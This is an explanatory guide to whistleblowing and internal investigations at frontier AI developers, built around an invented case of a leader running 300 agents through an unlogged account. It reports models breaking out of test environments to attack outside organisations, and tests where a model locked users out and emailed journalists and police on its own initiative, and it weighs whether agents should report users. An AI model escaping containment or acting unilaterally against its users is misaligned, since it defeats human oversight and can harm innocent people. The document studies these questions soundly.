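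Google DeepMind gave much stronger answers. It said its policies covered breaches of its safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns, and that staff could go to regulators if the company missed its own deadlines. It pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said it also had several internal whistleblowing policies. AIWI evidently did not think the code was enough, because in January 2026 it still listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy.

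OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the institute that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management independently and hire outside experts without approval. These self-descriptions are hard to reconcile with how little some of the companies have published. An employee at Meta or Microsoft should start with the general code of conduct and ask the compliance team, in neutral terms, whether a separate policy covers AI.

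### The emailed warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives with worries about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests (DT Next also published the article, as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). According to the article, the executives dismissed the warning, replying that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

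The reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the accounts of the employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took any security report or concern seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

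The two employees might have done better with one of those channels. An executive can answer an email and do nothing more, but compliance has to track a report and decide whether it should go further. The employees would have had a dated record and a second reader who was not responsible for the release date. They could also have asked later what had happened to their report.

A formal report might still have failed. OpenAI's policy lists weaknesses in monitoring as an example of an AI Safety Concern, so compliance would probably have reviewed the warning without a formal investigation and could have left the decision with the same executives. OpenAI's published deadlines, an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, are also part of its process for misconduct. There would have been a stronger case for applying them to a report that also alleged misconduct, such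 as someone knowingly skipping monitoring that company policy required.

Formal channels can also be slow. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, told the Times that his team had found a bug that exposed users' private chat logs and submitted it to OpenAI's official bug bounty programme. The report stalled until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who were all responsive.

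So the engineer should use both routes. She can file the report first and then send the head of security a short message: "I filed report [number] today. It concerns a training run that may start on Monday." Filing creates a numbered record that is hard to lose, and the message alerts someone who can act on it. An employee who has already emailed an executive can forward the email to compliance and ask them to log it as a report.

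### Anonymity when only three people know

Anonymous reporting software prevents people from using the system to identify a reporter. OpenAI, for example, says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous user of its Integrity Line, and that its staff can send the user questions through the same system. But someone can still work out who wrote a report by reading it.

If the leader in the invented case learns only that someone has questioned his computing charges, he may suspect any of his 12 staff, or someone in finance. If the report also gives the account's name and explains that the agents are writing training examples, he can narrow the suspects to the three engineers who know both facts. The draft report in the previous section also contains the words "He told me on [date]", and the leader will remember whom he told, so no software can hide who wrote the report.

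| Detail in the report | Who could have supplied it | A less revealing version |
|---|---|---|
| The charges show about 300 agents | Anyone who can see the charges | Leave it as it is |
| The account's name | The three engineers | "Please check which accounts this project's agents use" |
| The agents are writing training examples | The three engineers | "Please find out what the agents produce before the next training run" |
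| He said that the chief executive had approved the work | The engineer he told, through whom the other two know | "Please ask everyone who could have approved this whether they did" |

The less revealing report omits the fact that makes the matter urgent, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. She could send that version first, ask through the anonymous line who will read the answers, and supply the rest once she knows. But with a training run due on Monday, she may not have time.

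She can avoid some other clues to her identity. A screenshot may show her user name or open tabs, so she should describe what she saw instead. She should send the report from a device and network that the company does not manage, if company rules allow it. Unless the matter is urgent, she should not report the morning after she questioned the leader, because the timing would suggest that she sent it. She can also ask compliance to start with a check that looks routine, such as a review of every account that skips normal logging, so that the leader does not immediately learn of the complaint.

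With three suspects, the leader may also guess wrong. If the engineer who found the configuration file reports him anonymously, the leader could retaliate against the colleague who asked him the question. The three should talk about this before any of them reports, though none needs the others' permission.

They may decide that anonymity isn't worth much here and report together under their own names. Bad reviews for three people are harder to explain away than bad reviews for one, and compliance can question all of them. Each should write down what she remembers before they compare notes, because witnesses who prepare an account together tend to end up remembering events the same way. They can still ask compliance to keep their names from the leader. A signed report also shows that the company knew who had raised the concern, which could help them if they ever have to prove retaliation.

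If only one of them is willing to come forward, she has a harder choice. She is probably better off making a confidential report under her own name to someone she trusts in compliance than an anonymous one that would identify her anyway. The risk from the leader would be much the same, but an investigator could call her the same afternoon.

### The advice to avoid internal channels

Some whistleblower advocates would tell her not to report inside the company. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders in general to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. AIWI repeats the warning, but its own, milder advice is to see a lawyer first.

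AIWI cites two statistics that appear to support the stronger advice. 75% of successful whistleblowers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 reported internally first, as did 95% of the people in retaliation cases that AIWI says the SEC documented.

Combining these figures makes retaliation look about 6.3 times as likely for people who reported internally first. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 whistleblowers reported internally first and 250 went straight to the government. If 100 of them suffered retaliation, and 95 of those had reported internally, the retaliation rate would be 12.7% (95 of 750) for internal reporters and 2% (5 of 250) for the others.

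This would be a frightening number if the two percentages described the same people, but they come from different sources and measure different things.

The 75% comes from the SEC's report on fiscal year 2021. The SEC pays awards to people whose information leads to successful enforcement, and about 60% of that year's recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. According to National Law Review, more than 75% of those insiders had either raised their concerns internally or "understood that their supervisor or relevant compliance personnel knew of the violations", so some of them may have told nobody at work. The 75% of insiders amounts to about 45% of all award recipients.

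The 95% figure matches a count of court decisions in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, and does not seem to come from the SEC. They looked at reported decisions from 2010 to 2018 under two US laws that protect people who report corporate fraud. In 18 of the 19 cases with a finding of illegal retaliation (95%), the whistleblower had reported only internally. In a wider set of 102 cases, 91% involved retaliation solely for internal reports, 5% solely for reports to the government, and 4% for both.

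The two groups hardly overlap. Everyone who received an SEC award had reported to the SEC, but 18 of the 19 whistleblowers in Kohn and colleagues' study had never reported externally. That study would count an insider who told her manager first and the SEC later as having reported both ways. The ratio of 6.3 therefore compares people who used both routes with people who used only one. It is also fragile, because reclassifying one of the 19 cases would lower it to about 2.8.

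Kohn and colleagues argue that internal whistleblowers face higher rates of retaliation, but they measured these whistleblowers' share of lawsuits, not how often they faced retaliation. If 91% of all corporate whistleblowers reported only internally, we would expect about 91% of retaliation cases to involve them even if both routes were equally dangerous. Calculating the rate would also require the number of employees who reported internally and came to no harm. Those employees are missing from both sets of figures, because someone whose manager fixed the problem has no reason to sue and probably none to write to the SEC.

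A manager cannot punish someone for a report unless he knows or suspects that she made it. The SEC accepts confidential and anonymous tips, and Kohn and colleagues themselves think that anonymity has helped to reduce retaliation against people who report externally. If so, part of the apparent danger of internal channels is the danger of being identified. *Whistleblower Retaliation*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that Stephen Kohn helped to found, likewise advises whistleblowers to keep their identity hidden from their employer. An external report about the invented leader would do little to hide the engineers' identities if an agency then asked the company about facts that only three people knew.

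Kohn also chairs the National Whistleblower Center, and his firm represents whistleblowers. His advice may still be right, and his clients have presumably given him good reasons for it. But his clients' cases went badly enough that they needed a lawyer. An outside agency may also have had clear authority over those cases, which is common in securities fraud and much less common in the private misuse of an AI model.

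The advice is strongest when top executives are behind the wrongdoing, an agency has the power to act, and a warning would give the company time to destroy evidence. The invented case differs in most of these respects. The leader may have broken no law, so it is not obvious that any agency could act. The company can suspend the account in minutes and delay the training run, and nobody outside could do either before Monday. Only the chief executive's supposed approval favours following the advice, and so far the engineers have heard of that approval only from the leader.

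The engineers should therefore report internally, to compliance and security at the same time, and speak to their own lawyer the same day. They can still report outside the company later. OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company first, but the engineers should ask the lawyer whether waiting would cause them to lose any legal protection.

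## How compliance and security should handle the report

Suppose the three engineers send a joint report to compliance and security at 6 p.m. on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The next model's training run starts on Monday 15 June, so the company has three working days to decide whether to use the agents' output. A compliance officer would normally begin by asking the project leader to explain. In this case she has to keep him out of every decision about the report but still treat him fairly, because he may have had permission.

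### The first evening

The compliance officer should acknowledge the report that evening, give the engineers a case number and tell them who is handling it. OpenAI's target of two business days is quick enough for most complaints, but waiting until Thursday would use up most of the time before the training run. She should also check who will be able to see the case file before she opens it. If the company's ticketing system automatically copies in an employee's manager, the leader will learn of the report from the acknowledgement.

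Next she should check for conflicts of interest and exclude from the case anyone who works for the leader, approved any part of his project or would miss a target if the training run slipped. The claim about the chief executive makes this harder, since the heads of compliance and security probably both work for him. They can still suspend an account and copy logs, but someone who does not answer to him, such as the chair of the board's audit committee or a law firm hired by that committee, should supervise the case. An investigator chosen by the leader or the chief executive might avoid findings that would embarrass either man.

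To decide how urgent the matter is, the head of security needs to know whether the agents are still running, who can read their output, and whether anything irreversible could happen before morning. She should check the training team's list of data sources herself instead of asking the leader, because he could say that the output was never meant for Monday's run, and the case would then drop to the bottom of the queue.

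### Interim measures

To be fair, interim measures should still look reasonable if the leader turns out to be innocent. Security should therefore suspend the account that bypasses logging, pause the 300 agents, and keep their output out of the training run until someone has reviewed it. It should not lock the leader out of everything, and his team can continue its approved search for bugs through a logged account. Nobody should delete the output, because it is evidence and may be usable if his approval was genuine.

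The head of security could write to him:

> We have paused [account] and the agents using it because their activity is not reaching the normal logs. Your team can continue its approved work through [logged account]. The pause is a precaution, not a finding about anyone's conduct. Please keep all files and messages about these agents' runs. [Investigator] would like to hear your side at 10 this morning. If the pause will cause damage we don't know about, please call me now. We will review the pause by 5 p.m. on Thursday.

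The message does not mention a complaint, and a routine check of unlogged accounts could have led to the same message. The review date matters because a pause without one can become a penalty that nobody decided to impose.

Security should tell the leader only after the pause is in place. With a day's warning, he could move the agents to another account or persuade someone to let them finish.

When a company does not know who is responsible, it may do better to watch for a few days. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. A camera the company then put in the room filmed an engineer checking behind the television where the recorder had been, according to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. In the invented case, the engineers already know who is running the agents, so waiting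 would mostly allow more unlogged output.

### Copying the logs

Unless the agents are doing damage and must be stopped immediately, security should save whatever exists only while they run, such as their working memory and temporary files, before pausing them. Then it should copy the output folder, the sign-ins, the computing charges, the configuration file's history and the record of who created the account and when. The agents' activity is missing from the normal logs, but these records can show when the runs began, how large they were and what the agents wrote.

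A security analyst outside the leader's reporting line should make the copies, with a colleague watching. They should store them where neither the leader nor his staff can change anything, and record a digital fingerprint of each file so they can later prove the copies are unchanged. If the leader's deputy made the copies, he could leave out a file, and even an honest deputy's work would be open to doubt. These precautions also protect the leader, because if his project folder contains a written exception, nobody can quietly remove it.

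This work is much easier if the company already has controls for managing incidents and reviewing infrastructure. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 included a set process for security analysts to manage each incident as a case. Under the same plans, engineers would define all new production infrastructure in code, and the security team would review infrastructure changes. With a rule like that, someone would probably have had to write the unlogged account into the code, and a reviewer could have asked what it was for.

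When a leader makes a request, one of the two approvers should come from outside his team. The leader should also have no permission to edit or delete the logs. A company could also compare its computing bills with its logs every day. If the logs showed 20 agents but the bills showed enough computing use for 300, the company would see the gap even if the leader had switched to another account.

These controls also have to work against people more senior than him. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research restrict every employee's ability, including the chief executive's, to get around the rules on internal use. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. For that stage, it plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development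 and uses AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. This goal doesn't show that Anthropic could catch the invented leader today.

### Hearing the leader

The leader will probably go straight to the chief executive when the pause begins. Just before security acts, the chair of the audit committee, or a lawyer acting for the committee, should therefore ask the chief executive what he approved. The investigator can then interview the leader within the hour and the three engineers separately later that day.

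The leader needs enough detail to answer the allegation, including the dates, the account, the number of agents and the terms of the approval he allegedly exceeded. He should be able to produce records, name witnesses and correct the notes of his interview. The investigator should base her questions on the computing charges and the configuration file, because a question about what he said in his office on Tuesday would identify the engineer he said it to. He will probably bring up the chief executive's approval himself. If he doesn't, she can ask whether anyone changed the project's terms.

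It is disputed whether OpenAI gave one of its researchers enough detail about why it dismissed him. On 1 October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

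OpenAI has said the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter but has not said how, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if Korbak's account is complete, he could not have shown that a particular message was authorised, because he did not know which message was at issue.

OpenAI's security team had also asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relayed The Wall Street Journal's reporting. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, so the evidence may well have been on their phones. The evidence about the invented leader is mostly on company systems, so the investigator should start there. If he says that the chief executive approved the runs by text, she can ask both men for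 that text without searching the rest of their phones.

### Deciding the case and putting things right

The investigator should write and sign her findings before anyone discusses a punishment. She should state what happened, which rule it broke, if any, and what she could not establish. An executive outside the leader's reporting line can then decide on discipline, or the board if the evidence implicates the chief executive. A leader with influence at this stage could have the findings softened without disputing any facts, for example by getting someone to change "ran 300 agents outside the logs" to "left a gap in the documentation".

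The pause stops the runs but doesn't remove the training examples, so the data team has to find every copy and decide whether to review or discard them. If the company had already trained on them, it might have had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. Security should look for other accounts that skip the logs, since the leader may not be the only person using one. If the chief executive did approve the runs in conversation, the company also needs a rule that waiving logging requires written approval from more than one person. Someone other than the leader should confirm that these steps are complete.

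Compliance should tell the engineers whether it found a breach and what the company changed, though it may have to keep the leader's punishment private. It should send this message itself, because if the leader passes on the result, he learns who was waiting for it.

OpenAI's published check for retaliation is optional and limited to certain types of concern. The company says it "may" contact the reporting employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, and it names retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, but not the misuse of models. The engineers should therefore ask for the check in writing when the case closes. Forty-five days is also too soon to catch a poor rating in December, so compliance should look again after the next performance review and compare each engineer's rating, pay and duties with those from before the report. Until then, the leader should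 not be able to change any of them without a second signature from someone outside his team.

### How independent the rules are at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table compares OpenAI's process for misconduct with what Anthropic commits to in its RSP when someone reports a breach of that policy. Anthropic's separate reporting policy adds detail.

| Step | OpenAI, for misconduct | Anthropic, under the RSP |
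|---|---|---|
| First response | Aims to acknowledge within two business days | Promises to investigate "promptly" |
| Who handles it | Usually compliance, employee relations, security or security's lawyers, after a conflict check | Staff can choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the Officer |
| Update to the reporting employee | Within 30 days, absent extenuating circumstances | No deadline in the RSP |
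| Telling the board | May notify the audit committee, depending on seriousness | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |
| Protection afterwards | May check for retaliation after 30 to 45 days, for some concerns | Promises protection from retaliation but schedules no check in the RSP |

OpenAI's process is most vulnerable near the end, when the investigator takes her findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". In the invented case, that manager might be the chief executive. It is unclear whether "alignment" lets the manager choose only the penalty or also reopen the finding. Under OpenAI's policy, the decision on whether someone broke a rule comes before this conversation, so an investigator who signs and files her findings first has some protection. She would have more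 protection if notifying the audit committee were mandatory rather than optional.

Anthropic does better here because its directors hear each quarter about every report of a suspected breach, including those that investigators could not substantiate. An executive would therefore find it hard to suppress a report completely. But a report made in June might not reach the directors until September, long after the training run.

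The Responsible Scaling Officer also has conflicting duties. The Officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models, interprets the RSP, and receives reports of alleged breaches. If the leader's runs followed from a decision the Officer approved, the Officer could end up judging that decision. An engineer can go to another executive instead, but that executive may well answer to the chief executive. The RSP guarantees that a report will reach a board member only if it concerns the Officer, so a report about the chief executive has no such guarantee.

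Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer might discover that nobody had investigated a report, but is not asked to judge whether an investigator reached the right conclusion.

At both companies, then, an investigator could probably handle a report about an ordinary project leader fairly, but neither company's rules ensure that someone independent of the chief executive will decide a case involving him.

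### The deadlines in law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to have an internal process for anonymous reports. According to Kodama and Chen, a developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The duty, as FindLaw reproduces it, applies when a covered employee (one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents) believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The company must update that employee every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. This is stricter than OpenAI's promise of a single update and a notice when the matter is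 closed.

At least once a quarter, the company must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing, but the exception does not forbid doing so. The exception may not even cover the chief executive in this invented case, because the engineers have only repeated the leader's claim that the chief executive approved the runs, which is not clearly an allegation of wrongdoing. Compliance should keep the report from him anyway, and the engineers could help by writing, "If the chief executive approved this without a record, we are also reporting that decision."

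The three engineers may fall outside the process. They look for software bugs, so they may not count as covered employees, and 300 agents writing training examples may pose no catastrophic risk. The transparency rules are a more promising route. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to comply with it. If the company promised in its framework to log all internal use of its models, the leader's account may have put it in breach.

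SB 53 also gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Kodama and Chen list four kinds of critical safety incident: death or injury from loss of control of a model, a catastrophic risk that materialises, unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls. The invented case is none of these on the facts so far. A person, not a model, chose the account that skips the logs. If the investigation showed that the agents had hidden their own activity, the company might have to report it.

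SB 53 exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, according to the text on Counsel Stack, which may reassure a company that might hesitate to report for fear of publicity. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If such an assessment omitted the leader's 300 agents, the company should check whether it needs correcting. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

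The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires the recipient to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If the company never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days end. The channel must also keep unauthorised staff from seeing the report, so letting the invented leader read the case file would be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

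Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also meet deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the leader had copied the weights to an outside server on 9 June, a signatory that found out that day would have until Sunday 14 June to tell the European AI Office.

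### A timetable for the invented case

The timetable below follows the strictest of these rules at each point, whether or not it would bind the company.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Who decides | Deadline to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 9 June, evening | Acknowledge the report, check for conflicts, copy the records | Compliance officer and head of security | OpenAI: 11 June. Directive: 16 June |
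| Wed 10 June, 9 a.m. | Ask the chief executive what he approved | Chair of the audit committee | None |
| Wed 10 June, 9:30 a.m. | Save the agents' working memory, then pause them and the account | Head of security | SB 53, if lives are at risk: 6 p.m. |
| Wed 10 June, from 10 a.m. | Hear the leader, then interview the engineers | Investigator | None |
| Thu 11 June, 5 p.m. | Renew, narrow or lift the pause | Head of security, with the audit committee's chair | The date promised to the leader |
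| Fri 12 June | Start training without the output, or postpone it | An executive outside the leader's reporting line, with the chair's agreement | Training starts on 15 June |
| Wed 24 June | Last day to report a critical safety incident, if there was one | Legal department, with outside counsel | SB 53: 15 days |
| Wed 1 July | Sign the findings, decide on discipline and corrections, tell the engineers | Investigator, then an executive outside the reporting line or the board | None |
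| Thu 9 July | Update the engineers if the case is still open | Compliance officer | OpenAI: 30 days. SB 53: monthly |
| 31 July to 15 August | First check for retaliation | Human resources staff who do not support the leader's team | OpenAI: 30 to 45 days after closing |
| Wed 9 September | Last day for feedback | Compliance officer | Directive: three months |
| After the next performance review | Second check for retaliation | The same human resources staff | None |

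The investigation could easily take longer than three weeks, especially if the leader and the chief executive disagree about what was said. But the decision on Friday 12 June does not have to wait for it. The company can leave the examples out of the training run without deciding whether anyone did anything wrong.

### AI systems as witnesses

The agents' logs and files may be the best evidence of what the leader asked for. A normal log would contain his instructions, the tools the agents used and what they produced. If there is no log, the instructions may survive in a configuration file, and the training examples will be dated. If he told the agents to "write training examples for the next model", he can hardly claim that they drifted away from looking for bugs.

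An investigator should be careful about asking a model what happened. Unless the developer has given it a stored memory, a new copy of the model knows nothing about the earlier runs and may make up a plausible story. The model can still help her sort thousands of files if she checks the important ones herself.

The case of the hidden recorder at OpenAI includes records of ordinary chatbot use. The engineer on camera was Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked there since July 2025. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the criminal complaint alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. It also alleges that a chatbot account associated with his spouse received prompts between 24 and 30 September about building, hiding and remotely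 accessing a continuous audio recorder. Employees found the device about two days after it was installed.

OpenAI said it identified the employee by using its own models to understand the device and where it had come from. It also had more conventional evidence. The camera filmed Alfozan on 5 October, and security staff found a similar recorder that day in a bag with his identification.

Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI in September. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that he allegedly made transcripts with AI and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. The Tom's Guide headline *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* is therefore fair if readers notice "allegedly". He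 allegedly used AI for planning and transcription, but the audio was captured with an ordinary recorder. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan is charged with trying to intercept oral communications with a device, and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a federal magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond over prosecutors' objections, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that it was wrong to presume their investigation was complete.

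The prompts about the recorder came from an account linked to someone else, so investigators still have to show who typed them. The same problem would arise if several people on the invented leader's team shared the unlogged account. His questions to the company's internal assistant could be revealing, for instance if he had asked how to run agents without logging. But the investigator should search only the relevant dates and subjects. Employees will be less willing to file a complaint if they learn that one complaint exposes everything they have ever typed.

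### Whether a model should report people

The 300 agents presumably had better information about the leader's project than the three engineers, who found out by chance. If the agents' instructions included the project's approval, they could have detected on the first day that the work didn't match it. The case for letting models report people becomes stronger as leaders replace staff with agents, because fewer people are left to notice unauthorised use.

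Developers have so far told their models not to act alone. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a model should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone at the company is bypassing official processes, for example to train it without authorisation. It should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. It may raise concerns with the people it works for and use a reporting channel that someone with the authority has opened to it, but for now it should essentially rule out reporting people to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic reasoned that Claude's judgment was not yet good enough and that mistakes could be serious. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, listed whistleblowing among the goals that a model must not adopt for itself.

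Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 show why developers worry. Testers put the model in invented scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it control of a computer and told it to take initiative. It often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. The model is old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models would do this. But it shows that the wording of the prompt can affect whether a model reports someone, and a project leader may be the one who writes the prompt.

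Even an accurate model would report many innocent people, because real breaches are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, 20 of which involve a real breach. A model that reports 90% of real breaches and wrongly reports one in 1,000 of the other tasks would produce 18 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. If it emailed the police each time, 98% of the people it reported would have done nothing wrong. An exception may also be recorded somewhere the model cannot read, and someone with a grudge could plant a false document for it to find.

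These are good reasons to keep models from contacting outsiders, but they are much weaker against a flag that goes only to the company's security team. An analyst, or a simple program, could compare each flag with the list of approvals and dismiss most of the false ones before anyone was accused. The flag should include what the approval allowed and what the user asked for, but no judgment about his motives. In the invented case, "project approved for 20 agents; 300 running" would have been enough. Security would have to control the channel so that the leader could not switch it off by rewriting the agents' instructions.

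## Taking a concern about an executive to the board

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 June, the chair of the audit committee asks the chief executive what he approved for the project leader's team. He answers that on Friday 29 May he told the leader to have agents write training examples, to run as many agents as he needed, and to use the unlogged account because logging would slow them down. He wrote none of this down. He thinks the decision was his to make, and he wants to know who complained.

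So the leader told the truth. But the company's rules require the head of security to agree to any waiver of logging, and the chief executive never asked her. Everyone who would normally judge whether the chief executive broke the rule works for him.

### When a report has to go over management

A report should go to someone above the managers involved if its subject is an executive, if an executive approved the conduct, or if the investigator answers to either of them. If it implicates the chief executive, it has to reach the board, because only the directors are above him. Other reports do not always have to go that far. If the head of research had ordered the runs on his own authority, the chief executive could have appointed someone from outside research to investigate.

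The engineers did not have to wait for his answer before asking for an independent investigator. If the leader's claim had been false, the request would have done the company very little harm.

In this case compliance brought in the audit committee on the first evening. If it had not, one of the engineers could have written to the committee's chair:

> On 9 June three of us reported a possible breach of company rules to compliance and security (case [number]). The person we reported says that the chief executive approved the conduct orally. I do not know whether this is true. Compliance and security both answer to the chief executive, so please assign the case to someone who does not. By Friday 12 June the company must make a decision that may be hard to reverse. Please tell me how to send you the details securely, and do not pass my name to management.

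The message leaves out the model, the agents and the account because many directors have jobs elsewhere and may read their mail on another company's system. She should also find out who opens the board's mail. The corporate secretary often does, and may report to the company's top lawyer, who reports to the chief executive.

### Which directors to approach

Independent directors sit on the board but do not work for the company or have other ties to it that could bias them. The audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors, normally consists of independent directors, so its chair is usually the best first contact for a report of misconduct.

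OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the business the Foundation controls. Bret Taylor chairs both. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board but oversees safety and security practices across the organisation, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. It had four members in November 2025, including the retired general Paul Nakasone. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

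The committee has become more independent of the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was a member when OpenAI (2024) set it up, and it could then only make recommendations to the full board. He left later that year, and OpenAI gave the committee authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) published, that agreements with state attorneys general largely confirmed the committee's existing powers. He would not say whether it had ever delayed a release.

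Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) credits the committee with "final authority" over new models, which is stronger than OpenAI's own description. The power OpenAI has publicly described covers releases, and the invented leader's agents have released nothing. The committee could ask questions about them, but the full board may have to give the order to stop.

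OpenAI lists no way for staff to contact a director, and its compliance team does not have to pass reports on to the board. But staff may raise misconduct in whatever way they find most comfortable, so writing to the audit committee's chair appears to be allowed. An engineer at OpenAI should report the conduct to the audit committee and the safety problem to Kolter's committee, and tell each committee about the other report.

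Anthropic's board includes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president. Anthropic's December 2025 policy sent some reports to her, but she would be the wrong person to receive one about her brother. An employee with such a report should take it to a director who is not an executive.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. In May 2025 the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board. Recent trustees include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The trustees could use their appointments to replace directors who kept ignoring serious reports. But replacing directors is slow, and an employee should not assume that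 the Trust investigates complaints. She should write to an independent director first and go to the trustees if the board does nothing.

These routes are weaker when the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Meta's directors can still investigate him, but he can replace them.

### What directors and officers owe the company

A director who receives the engineer's letter has a legal reason to take it seriously. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery said directors must try to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Directors can breach this duty by having no such system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not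 just carelessness, and most of these claims fail.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings to it. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. The directors of a frontier AI developer would have trouble arguing that control of its models is less central to its business.

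In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers (senior executives) have a duty of oversight too. McDonald's shareholders had accused its head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court said officers must look out for problems in their own area and report them upwards. It refused to dismiss the claim against him at that stage, but did not find him liable.

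This matters to the head of security in the invented case because logging is her area, and she now knows that her boss waived it without asking her. If she says nothing to the directors because she is afraid of him, she may be breaching her own duty to the company.

These cases mostly concern broken laws, and courts are much more reluctant to hold directors responsible for ordinary business risks. The chief executive broke a company rule, but the directors would face a greater risk of liability if the missing logs also put the company in breach of SB 53.

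An engineer usually can't enforce any of this herself. Shareholders bring most of these lawsuits on the company's behalf. But her dated letter would make it hard for a director to claim later that nobody had told him.

### What changes when a company lists its shares

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, gives employees of listed companies a more direct route to directors. Under section 301, the audit committee must have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and employees must be able to submit these concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense.

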